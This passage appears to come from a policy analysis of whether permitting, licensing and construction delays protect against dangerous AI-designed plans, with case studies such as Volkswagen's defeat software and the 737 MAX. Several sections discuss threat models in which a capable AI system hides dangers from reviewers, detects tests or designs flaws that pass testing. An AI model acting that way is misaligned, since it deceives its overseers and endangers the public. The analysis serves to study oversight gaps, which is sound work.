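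The courts have so far sided with the opponents. In June the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuit, supported by a Pentagon declaration. The judge refused on 19 October, holding that the government cannot end a private group's case on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). On 30 October she also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She found that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's opinion does not bind the court, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026). The case continues, and she has not yet decided on penalties. Less than two weeks later, the state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing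 SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (2026).

By the time of the October rulings, the company had been running turbines in Southaven for about fourteen months. The neighbours' lead time ended when the first turbine started, regardless of when the permit was eventually issued. The premise of Passage failed with the regulator's agreement, and the power to stop the turbines lay with a private group that had to spend months arguing that it was allowed to sue.

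Going ahead and paying a fine can also cost less than waiting. The lawsuit seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. If a data centre held $20 billion of chips that lost their value over five years, leaving them idle would cost about $11 million a day, more than three times that maximum.

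The xAI case is an imperfect parallel, because gas turbines are familiar and nobody overlooked their pollution. The reactor company could not do what xAI did, because nobody will sell it nuclear fuel without a licence. Sponsors can most easily proceed before approval when anyone can buy the equipment and the law is unclear, which is true of much of what an AI might design.

### The selection objection

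If careless and malicious people can avoid slow steps such as permitting, financing and procurement, the delay falls mainly on those who obey the rules. It could then postpone many useful projects without slowing the worst ones.

This objection draws on an argument Eliezer Yudkowsky made while discussing economic growth with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a written exchange published in November 2021. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy visibly before it became overwhelmingly powerful, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep much of the progress from showing up in the economy. People could already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, so an AI that did it in an hour would barely change when anyone got vaccinated. An AI that could drive would still need officials to allow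 its cars on the road. Growth might therefore look ordinary until somebody built a system that could get around the institutions, and by then it would be too late to react.

Yudkowsky called the rest of the vaccine's timetable bureaucratic, which is unfair because much of that time went to the trials that established that the vaccines worked. But the argument about who gets delayed doesn't depend on this. Suppose the implementation chain stops 31% of the dangerous plans that enter it, as in the starting case of the earlier formula. If the plans that enter the chain account for half of all the harm from dangerous plans, the chain prevents about 16% of the total. If they account for only a tenth, it prevents about 3%, while still delaying every useful project.

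Gates can be worthwhile even if they miss the worst people. Aircraft inspections do not stop hijackers, but they make flying much safer. Honest design errors are probably most common in lawful projects, because most projects are lawful, and a company that has made such an error has no reason to avoid review. The selection objection therefore applies strongly to deliberate misuse but only weakly to errors.

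Another reply is that the largest physical harms still need large physical works, which take time and are hard to hide. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan, plenty of money and trained chemists, and it put up a large building to make nerve gas. Its two main attacks killed about twenty people, far fewer than it had hoped. Neighbours of the building complained of strange smells in July 1994, police found chemical traces in the soil that November, and a newspaper reported the find on New Year's Day. The police were slow to move against a registered religion. They had planned a raid for 22 March 1995, but the cult attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March. Making a weapon on that scale took long enough for people to notice, but the police did not act in time to prevent the attack.

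A government can hide even very large works. Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, disguised as an ordinary building, and international inspectors did not know about it until after Israel bombed it in September 2007. A dangerous plan can also exploit works that already exist. The Stuxnet computer worm probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, all of which Iran had built itself. And if Yudkowsky is right about microscopic factories that copy themselves, they could start small and produce large works only after it was too late to stop them, much as a hundred toads multiplied into 200 million.

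The reply is still good for most physical projects that people know how to build today. It is weakest for software and anything that reproduces.

### Can people judge a plan they could not have written?

The plans in the rest of this section go through permit, financing and procurement reviews, and they are dangerous because the reviewers see nothing wrong with them. *AGI Ruin* gives a general reason to expect such plans from a system much more capable than its reviewers.

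1. A plan is worth getting from such a system because it relies on something that people did not know or would not have thought of.
2. The plan has its effects in the real world, which people understand only partly.
3. Reviewers therefore cannot work out all of its effects by reading it.
4. A system that wants to get a harmful plan approved can choose one that looks good to them.

MIRI's essay adds that practice on weaker systems may not prepare people for stronger ones, because some problems, such as deliberate deception, may first appear when a system is already dangerous. Engineers usually learn from failures and try again, but Yudkowsky argues that people cannot do this if the first serious failure kills everybody.

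Christiano published a list of disagreements with the essay in June 2022. He argued, among other things, that checking a piece of research is usually much easier than producing it. For example, an engineer who could never have invented a new pump can still measure how much water it moves. This seems right for checking whether a plan works, but much less so for checking whether it also has other effects. Engineers need only one successful run to confirm that a reactor produces electricity, but to confirm that it has no harmful effects, they would have to rule out every way it could cause harm, including ways nobody has listed.

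Engineers can partly address this by limiting the damage from a fault without knowing what the fault is. A strong containment building protects the neighbours from many kinds of accident, including some that the designers never considered. Reviewers can also insist on a simple design with wide safety margins, or refuse any part whose purpose nobody can explain. These rules exclude some clever designs, but they reduce the number of effects that people have to foresee. All these measures protect only against harm that comes through the expected route, so containment would not stop strangers from turning Wentworth's fusion generator into a weapon.

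Yudkowsky's argument concerns plans powerful enough to stop everyone else in the world from building a dangerous AI. A plan for a cheaper reactor can be far less powerful, and many AI systems may be able to improve a reactor but not fool a roomful of nuclear engineers. The argument is also weaker for partial builds and trials, unless the designer plans for them, as Volkswagen's engineers did without being any more intelligent than the regulators.

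### Volkswagen's emissions software

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests. It used signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still, as it does when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The cars controlled their pollution properly during a test but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road.

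The Environmental Protection Agency had to certify the cars for each model year, so it approved them repeatedly between 2009 and 2015. The tests were accurate about what they measured. The cars would still have passed if the agency had spent ten years on each certification instead of a few months.

Outsiders found the problem by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid a small team at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment in the boot. The council expected to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. In its May 2014 report, the team found that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the standard.

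Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars that December to update their software. California's regulator kept testing and found that the update had not solved the problem. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. By then about 11 million cars worldwide had such software, nearly half a million of them in the United States. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated that year that the extra pollution from the cars in the United States would cause about 59 early deaths.

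The first cars had been on sale for more than five years before the road tests became public, and an admission came sixteen months later. The road tests took weeks. In the earlier formula, the discoverability term d was close to zero for the official test and high for a drive on the motorway.

Deceiving testers is easiest in plans that contain software, because software can detect a test and behave differently during it. A passive part such as a pipe cannot do this, but its designer can know how long the test will last. An AI system designing a reactor to fail could choose an alloy that withstands two years of testing but corrodes in its twelfth year. The best protection would be a test that the designer could not predict, but published licensing rules make most tests very predictable.

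The fraud also needed accomplices, some of whom could have reported it. A design-only AI would not need any to put a flaw in a drawing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, approved it in March 2017. The FAA had more than five years to study the aircraft, which was a new version of a type that airlines had flown since the 1960s. Two 737 MAXs crashed within two years of the model entering service. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

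Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. When that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

Boeing's staff had come close to finding the danger. In a 2012 simulator session, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble. Boeing still assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds.

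In 2016, about a year before approval, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful so that it would also work at low speeds. Key FAA staff did not know about the change. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the system. The fault was a design error, but concealment helped it pass certification.

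So for most of the five years, the regulator could not have studied the dangerous version of MCAS, because it did not exist yet. Two more years would have helped only if someone had reviewed MCAS again after the change. The AP1000's shield building had raised a similar problem, but the NRC's staff knew about that change and delayed approval until Westinghouse had tested it.

Longer flight testing would not have been an efficient way to find the fault either. The fleet had flown very roughly half a million times before regulators grounded it, with two fatal crashes, or about one per 250,000 flights. By the rule of three, a test programme would have needed about 750,000 flights without a crash to rule out a rate that high. A simulator session in which ordinary pilots faced a failed sensor could have shown the danger in an afternoon. Unlike the drug harms that appear only after years of use,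 this fault could have been found as soon as someone thought to test for it.

The response to the first crash was slow even though people now knew where to look. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a correction, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came 132 days after the first. Regulators then grounded the aircraft in the United States for twenty months, during which they and Boeing found other problems, including wiring that could short-circuit. Because regulators knew about the danger and could keep the aircraft on the ground, those twenty months were probably more useful than most of the five years before approval.

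### How much extra time helps

The formula can give a rough idea of how much difference extra time makes to each kind of dangerous plan. The values for d and λ below are invented, and f, R and s are the same as in the starting case.

| Kind of danger | d | λ | P with four years | P with eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest design error | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Harmful side effect that nobody asked about | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
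| Danger that the system has concealed | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Extra time helps most with honest errors. Real faults were found or corrected in the later months of the AP1000 and NuScale reviews. A review has to cover the final version of the design, as the 737 MAX shows, and include long tests if the error takes years to appear.

A delay can reveal side effects if people spend it observing what they plan to introduce in realistic conditions. Keeping cane toads in an enclosure with native predators for a few seasons would probably have shown that the toads were poisonous to them, while a few more years of reading about beetles would not have. Even a careful trial may not reveal harm that depends on what strangers will do with a design, because the people running the trial will use it as intended.

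Extra time alone does little to stop plans whose dangers are concealed. In the table, doubling the lead time raises the chance of stopping such a plan from about 2% to 4%. If reviewers instead found a test that the system had not prepared for, as the West Virginia team did, and this raised d from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance would rise to about 11% with the original lead time. Such a test is much harder to devise against a system that can predict what its reviewers will try.

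## How fast AI and industry could shorten the lead time

The protection from extra time lasts only if lead times stay long, as the premise of Persistence assumes. So far, officials have shortened reviews considerably, mostly without AI, while drug trials, factories and building sites have hardly sped up.

### Lead times before and after the reforms

The last column of the table shows whether each shorter lead time is a legal requirement, an official target, or something an agency has achieved.

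| Step | Earlier | Recent | Status of the recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC staff review of a new reactor | 41 months (NuScale, 2017–2020) | 18 months (TerraPower, 2024–2025, construction permit only) | Achieved |
| NRC final decision on a new reactor | 42 months planned for NuScale's staff review alone | 18 months | Target, by presidential order |
| Contested NRC hearing | Often several years | About a year, or six months for the simplest | Target, under a final rule |
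| Environmental impact statement, median | 3.5 years (2010–2018) | 2.2 years (2024) | Achieved |
| Environmental impact statement, limit | None in general | 2 years | Law since 2023, though agencies can extend it |
| Time allowed for suing over an environmental review | 6 years | 150 days | Law since December 2026 |
| FDA review of most new drugs | 33 months on average (1991) | 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | Target |
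| FDA review with a national priority voucher | 6–10 months | 1–2 months | Target, in a programme the FDA has reportedly shelved |
| Human trials of a new drug | 9.2 years on average (2011–2020) | No measured change | None |
| Wait for a large power transformer | About 50 weeks (2021) | 128 weeks (2025) | Longer than before |

The time needed for environmental statements fell by less than it seems. The 3.5-year figure includes the time to the agency's final decision, while the 2.2-year figure stops at the final statement. In the earlier data, that last step took a little under a tenth of the total, so three or four months of the drop come from the change of endpoint. 2024 may also have been unusually fast, since TechInformed's *OpenAI and PNNL test AI agents on NEPA drafting work* gives an official median of 2.8 years for 2019 to 2024.

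A legal limit can also change practice less than its wording suggests. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka, 2026), an analysis for the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, linked the 2023 page limits to only a modest shortening of environmental impact statements for energy projects.

The NRC issued its new schedules of 12 to 18 months on the day the president signed the order, according to its March 2026 conference presentation, *Efficiency in Action*. One of the agency's performance targets allows no more than a fifth of its licensing work to deviate by over 10% from the planned hours or schedule. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) argues that the agency is saving time without making its evaluations less careful. But a reviewer who finds something odd in month 16 now has a reason to hope it is unimportant, because investigating it could put the review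 behind schedule.

The steps that have become shorter are mostly paperwork, which is often a small part of the whole lead time. If the FDA cut its average review from 1.3 years to two months, a typical drug would reach the market only about 11% sooner, because the trials take 9.2 years. The health department also has a plan to speed up trials, Operation Trialblazer, but Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, expects some of the delay to remain.

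The assumption that current timescales will persist therefore looks fairly sound for total lead time but much weaker for examination time. A reactor still takes many years to build, but its reviewers may get less than half as long to study it as NuScale's reviewers had.

### AI tools for the people who apply

AI could shorten the work before a gate by helping companies prepare their applications. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes a demonstration of Gordian, a tool made by Everstar. Experts gave it safety documents other experts had written, mainly for a generic gas-cooled reactor, and it turned them into chapter 5 of an NRC licence application. It produced 208 pages in about a day, whereas a team would typically need four to six weeks. An expert who read the result judged it good enough for a first version.

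The Energy Department said the tool needed to get better at telling a safety limit from an operating range. For example, a coolant might normally stay between 280 and 300 degrees in pipes that are safe up to 340. If a draft gives 340 as the top of the normal range, the operators could run the plant with no safety margin. But the tool could point out missing or inconsistent information in its source documents that people might overlook through several rounds of review.

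Drafting seldom delays a licence application, although the Department of Energy announced the demonstration as a way to reduce licensing timelines. NuScale's first review ran long partly because the company had not finished its piping design or valve tests, and faster drafting could not have supplied either. The tool may have a larger effect on cost, because a company that can write an application with a fraction of the labour can afford to submit more.

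AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises the use of language models for nuclear licensing documents. It also warns of a conflict of interest, because AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms they want to power their data centres. An AI company could profit from the writing tool, the reactor and the electricity, and a delay would cost it money on all three.

AI tools for environmental reviews are more developed. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI* describes a project that began in 2023 and mainly serves the federal staff who write and manage these reviews. One tool searches more than 140,000 past documents, another sorts public comments by subject, and a third helps draft sections of impact statements.

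Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes a test of AI drafting that the laboratory ran with OpenAI. Nineteen experts built 102 test cases from published statements, and the researchers asked coding agents to write subsections of those statements from the source material. A coding agent is an AI system that breaks a job into steps, searches files and revises its own work. The researchers found the drafts promising but still in need of human oversight. They now want to help companies search past reviews and prepare permit documents too.

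### AI tools for the people who review

The NRC has been cautious in adopting AI. Its first generative AI tool, a chatbot called SimplifAI, dates from August 2025 and answers staff questions from the agency's own documents. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reported in March that the agency's official list of AI uses had four entries, compared with nearly 450 for the health department, and that most of the NRC's projects were still pilots. Wilkinson's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (2026) reports that the NRC's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said in September that she wanted inspectors to spend less time on administration and reviewers to find information faster.

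Another NRC official, Basia Sall, said in June that AI was already cutting months off licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). This may be true of some kinds of application, but the chatbot cannot explain much of the improvement for new reactors. Staff had finished NuScale's second review before the chatbot arrived, and TerraPower's review had only four months left at that point. In October 2026, staff completed the safety evaluation for Long Mott, a plant of four gas-cooled reactors in Texas (NRC, 2026, *Final Safety Evaluation*). They had the chatbot for most of that review, but it still took about seventeen months, nearly as long as TerraPower's.

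*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) projects that a system for handling exchanges between applicants and reviewers could cut nuclear review time by 65% and labour by up to 77%. The paper adds that this would require political will as well as software.

The FDA introduced its own chatbot, Elsa, across the agency in June 2025. Staff use it to summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels, among other things. A scientist who took part in an earlier pilot of AI-assisted review said that tasks which used to take three days now took minutes. The following month, however, CNN reported complaints from employees that Elsa invented studies and misrepresented real ones, so they lost time checking its answers. Changes in the agency's leadership have since made the pace of its AI plans uncertain, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will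 that change?*

| Task | Reported saving | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a chapter of a reactor application | About a day instead of four to six weeks | One demonstration |
| Sorting and summarising public comments | 94% of the time | More than ten real uses |
| Searching past environmental reviews | About 50% | Feedback from test users |
| Drafting a subsection of an impact statement | One to five hours, up to about 15% | A test with 19 experts |
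| Handling a whole nuclear review | 65% of the time | A projection |

In the environmental project, the savings are largest for sorting and searching and smallest for writing about a project's effects, which involves the difficult judgements. The whole review also shortens by a much smaller percentage than the individual tasks. If comment sorting takes two months of a 26-month review, a 94% saving shortens the review to about 24 months. Biologists who need to count fish in spring and autumn must still wait for both seasons.

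The comment tool could make an unusual danger harder to notice. It sorts comments into categories, some of which the staff define in advance. A comment from an engineer who has worked out how strangers might misuse the plant's by-products may not fit any of them, and an official who reads only the summary might never see it. An agency could avoid this by configuring the tool to set aside the comments it cannot classify and having a person read all of them.

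Agencies are already receiving AI-written documents with invented citations, incorrect references to regulations and generic text that does not describe the site, according to a 2026 presentation for NAEP, an association of environmental professionals. The government has made similar mistakes itself. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) covers a court ruling against the health department, though the case was about grant notices, not drug review.

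A reviewer can easily check an invented citation by looking it up, but an omission is harder to find, as NuScale's incomplete table of accident effects showed. AI could make omissions even harder to find if applicants and reviewers rely on similar systems. SimplifAI runs on an OpenAI model, and a company might well use a model from the same developer to write its application. If both models tend to overlook some kind of accident, the applicant's draft would leave it out and the reviewer's assistant might not flag the omission.

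The Interior Department's answer to such risks is to keep a "human in the loop". Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, a law firm's note for businesses, warns that opponents could use an agency's AI errors to challenge a project in court. That threat gave agencies and companies a good reason to check the drafts, but it is weaker now that a project's approval usually stands even if a court finds its environmental review inadequate.

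### Forty applications instead of four

The effect of AI on reviews depends heavily on how many plans arrive. If a licensing office has 32,000 staff hours a year for reviews and receives four applications, it can spend 8,000 hours on each. If AI makes design and drafting cheaper, the office might receive forty. If the law requires it to decide them all within the year, it can spend only 800 hours on each, even though the official lead time hasn't changed.

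In a version of the earlier formula, the chance that reviewers find a discoverable fault is 1 − exp(−μH), where H is the hours they spend on the application and μ (mu) is the discovery rate per hour. Suppose μ is 0.0002 and one application in twenty contains a serious but discoverable fault. Both numbers are invented.

| Applications a year | Hours for each | Discovery rate per hour | Chance of finding the fault | Faulty designs approved in ten years |
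|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,000 | Today's | 80% | 0.4 |
| 40 | 800 | Today's | 15% | 17 |
| 40 | 800 | 3 times today's | 38% | 12 |
| 40 | 800 | 10 times today's | 80% | 4 |
| 40 | 800 | 24 times today's | 98% | 0.4 |

With today's methods, ten times as many applications lead to about forty times as many faulty approvals, because reviewers have more faults to find and less time to find each one. AI that makes every hour of review ten times as productive would restore the old standard of review for each application, but the public would still face ten times as many faulty designs because the office would approve so many more applications. Keeping the total number of faulty approvals at its old level would require making each hour of review 24 times as productive.

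Such large gains are plausible for some faults. Seattle DJC's *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* (2026) reports on a tool that was 87% accurate at finding gaps in applications and 92% accurate at judging whether a design complied with the rules. A machine that checks thousands of drawings against a written code can easily outperform a tired official. But applicants can run the same tool before applying and correct whatever it finds. This makes designs safer, but most of the faults left in the application will be ones the tool cannot detect. Reviewers who rely on it will then find far fewer faults than its accuracy figures suggest.

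Without deadlines, the same office could keep spending 8,000 hours on each application. It would finish four a year while forty arrived, so the backlog would grow by 36 a year. After three years, 108 applications would be waiting, and a new one would wait 27 years for its review to begin. Nearly all of the increase in lead time would be waiting time. If AI cut the labour by 77%, as Dave projects, the office could complete about 17 reviews a year and would still fall further behind. No government would tolerate this for long. Governments would probably impose deadlines, exempt some projects or hire more reviewers, and only hiring more reviewers preserves the protection.

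It is not obvious that the NRC is preparing for a surge in applications. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, from September 2026, found that the agency had lost a net 500 or so staff in two years, mostly through voluntary retirement, while expecting a big increase in applications for advanced reactors. Congress gave the agency new powers in 2024 to hire directly and pay more, but by July 2026 it had used them only to award $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people. Officials said they first needed to finish a workforce planning tool, which they had postponed several times.

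Forty applications could share a few designs, however. If ten companies want to build the same reactor, the NRC can study the design once and then check only the sites and any changes, which is how the faster licences under the ADVANCE Act should work. The NRC would have the most to review if design became so cheap that every customer ordered a unique reactor. A regulator could discourage this by giving standard designs priority.

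### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions will make AI's effects unfold over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from people and organisations changing how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the first does not produce a sudden change in the last.

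"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI is adopted slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. It cites a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, which found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because each stage of road testing had to be safe enough to allow the next.

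They also point out that factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after the first central power station, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Where AI needs new knowledge about people, as in drug testing, it has to learn from experiments that societies will not let anyone expand quickly.

Most of this evidence concerns how fast people adopt AI, not how fast they carry out a plan that an AI has produced. The reactor company needs only a few design engineers who use AI, so hospitals, banks and schools could take thirty years to adopt it without delaying the reactor. Only the essay's points about regulation and experiments support the idea of a buffer.

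Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Faster institutions would be better evidence against it than faster AI progress. Congress rewrote the rules on environmental review in nine weeks, and the Energy Department created a way for test reactors to bypass the NRC. Both happened for ordinary political reasons. A government that believed it was in a race to build an AI-driven economy would have a stronger motive to make such changes.

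The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, made a related objection in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), pointing out that many professionals had started using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments create special economic zones where robot factories can expand without the usual red tape. The zones are fictional, but governments did waive peacetime procedures in the Second World War.

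In a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, members of the two camps agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody developed a much more general system, and that such a system would not be normal if it were built and adopted soon. The forecast of decades therefore depends partly on how capable AI becomes, whatever the institutions do.

In a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, again for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that slow adoption is no defence against deliberate harm, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology. They do expect someone planning a biological attack to need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and they want governments to strengthen the checks on obtaining these, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly. But they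 worry that the American government has accumulated too many veto points to do this well, so slow procedures can delay defences as well as new technology.

### Forecasts of much faster industry

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, expect physical production to speed up dramatically. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. First, AI tells human workers what to do and how to do it better, which the researchers think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace those workers and build more robots and factories. The researchers estimate that this system could double in size about once a year, using existing physical technology and with AI doing all the thinking. Finally, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

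Doubling output every year would quickly remove equipment queues. If GE Vernova reached its planned output of gas turbines and then doubled it every year, it would clear its backlog in about two and a half years instead of nearly five. Losing that wait would do little damage by itself, but inspectors and test crews would also have to work much faster to keep up with construction.

The second stage matters most for lead times and is the least certain. Nobody has run a robot economy that builds most of its own parts, and one missing component could delay the rest. The estimate also describes what production could do if people allowed it. New factories need land, electricity and permits, so Forethought's forecast depends on governments removing the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to last.

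Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these two. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that AI could achieve in five to ten years what would otherwise take biologists fifty to a hundred. The essay lists what would prevent even faster progress: experiments take time, some data do not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, people and laws restrict what anyone may do, and some things are physically impossible. Amodei expects these limits to slow AI heavily at first and less later, as it finds ways around some of them.

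According to Amodei, drug trials take so long largely because most drugs have only a slight benefit, which researchers need many patients to detect. Trials could show much sooner that a drug with a very large effect works, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, Amodei worried that AI would discover more drugs than the approval system could handle, and suggested lighter regulation for drugs that are clearly safe and effective.

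This is a good argument about benefits, but a drug that cures everyone within a month could still have harms that take years to appear. Its success would also make millions of people want it immediately, so more people would have taken it before anyone knew about the harms.

### Limits that a law can remove

The forecasts differ partly because they are based on different limits. Congress or a president can remove some of these limits very quickly, but others would remain even if every regulator closed.

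| Limit | What could reduce it | Forecast that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Permits, hearings and review periods | A new law or order, in weeks or months | Narayanan and Kapoor need these to last, and Forethought needs them to give way |
| Number of skilled reviewers | Money, training and AI tools, over months or years | Narayanan and Kapoor count on institutions adapting slowly |
| Factories, equipment and building workers | Investment, and perhaps robots, over years | Forethought expects rapid growth here |
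| The time a disease or side effect takes to develop | Better laboratory models and early warning signs, to an unknown degree | Amodei expects AI to work around part of it |
| Corrosion, metal fatigue and radiation damage | Accelerated tests, in part | No forecast removes it |

Even the last two limits can be loosened a little. Engineers often heat a material to make it age faster. Near room temperature, many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with each extra 10 degrees Celsius, so a test about 26 degrees hotter than normal could in principle produce twelve years of corrosion in two. A pipe that already runs hot would need a larger increase. Engineers must also know which reaction matters, because extra heat may cause damage that never occurs in service and fail to cause the damage that does. AI could help them choose a better test, but it could not confirm from theory alone that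 the test was right.

The present reforms and better drafting tools might let the reactor company finish design in a year, licensing in eighteen months, construction in four years and testing in six months. The total of seven years is slightly below the earlier range of eight to fifteen. Four years is quick for construction, but Japanese builders managed it at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in the 1990s. AI and deregulation can therefore bring the company close to the best past performance without changing the physical technology. Going far below seven years would require something like the factories and robots that Forethought describes.

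The pipe would take twelve years to corrode in either case. If a robot-run industry built one reactor of this design in the first year and doubled its output every year, it would have built more than 4,000 by the time the first pipe failed.

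## What delay costs and whether to keep some on purpose

The implementation chain delays every plan that goes through it, and most of those plans are useful. If the reactor company's plant would supply cheap electricity, its customers lose something each year it is delayed, whether or not anyone spends that year studying the pipes. Economists have estimated that such losses are large, but most of their estimates combine the cost of waiting with the cost of gathering evidence.

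### Estimates from drug regulation

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate in 1973 by studying the 1962 law that made companies prove that a new drug works. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) explains that he used earlier market trends to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. He concluded that the law had cut the number from 41 a year to 16. After allowing for the benefit of keeping useless drugs off the market, he estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their prescriptions.

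The main difficulty is knowing how many of the missing drugs would have been any good. Peltzman found that drugs the American Medical Association rated ineffective had a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before. Drug discovery was also slowing in other countries, but American output fell by 54% relative to Britain's, so the law probably explains much of the drop. The estimate covers the whole burden of proving that a drug works, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of idle months.

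Later work focused on the faster drug reviews that company fees have funded since 1992. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated the value to patients of earlier access and converted it into years of life. The result was 180,000 to 310,000 life-years saved, according to the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2006). Their "extreme upper bound" for life-years lost was 56,000. To reach it, they attributed to the fee law all the harm from drugs that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons, and assumed that those drugs helped nobody. Philipson and Sun valued the gain at $18–31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion.

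The upper bound is probably too low, because it depends on side-effect reports to the FDA, which miss many cases. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx, one of the withdrawn drugs, had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They cited a fatality rate of 44% for such cases, so even the lower figure implies about 39,000 deaths. That would exceed the bound if the victims lost an average of eighteen months of life. The quick review may have contributed to these deaths. The FDA approved Vioxx six months after Merck applied in November 1998. At the average pace of 1991, it would have decided in about August 2001, after the trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen.

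Some of the largest estimates come from the pandemic. Mulligan calculates what a six-month delay to the COVID-19 vaccines would have cost the United States. With 500,000 deaths a year and a vaccine that prevents 90% of them, the delay means 225,000 more deaths. Mulligan values each life at $2.1 million, far below the usual figure because most of those who died were old or already ill, for a total of about $470 billion. Another method, which also counts the work and schooling that people gave up to avoid infection, gives $0.7–2 trillion. Most of that range comes from an assumption that a vaccine would raise private production by 3% to 10%. Both methods price a delay to vaccines that are now known to work, but an official who has to decide before the trials finish doesn't have that knowledge.

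Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* covers a report estimating that approving medical products one to six years sooner could be worth trillions of dollars. The FDA's review averages 1.3 years, so most of a six-year reduction would have to come from the trials that test whether a drug is safe.

### Power lines and reactors

Estimates of what delay costs an energy project usually start from the value of the finished project. In 2022 Dev Millstein and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared wholesale electricity prices across the United States and found many pairs of places where the price differed by more than $15 per megawatt-hour on average. A 1,000-megawatt line between two such places could save about $130 million a year, which is a rough estimate of the cost of each year of delay. The figure is probably too high for a country that builds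 many lines, because each new line narrows the price difference that makes the next one valuable. It also leaves out the cost of building the line, which delay postpones.

The same year, Jesse Jenkins and colleagues at Princeton University used a model of the whole energy system to study the climate subsidies that Congress had just passed. They estimated that if the transmission network grew by only 1% a year, about its recent pace, the country would lose over 80% of the emissions cuts that the subsidies could bring in 2030. At 1.5% a year, it would lose about 25%. The result is very sensitive to the assumed growth rate, and the model doesn't separate permits from other causes of slow growth, such as disputes between states over who should pay. Congress has also since cut many of the subsidies.

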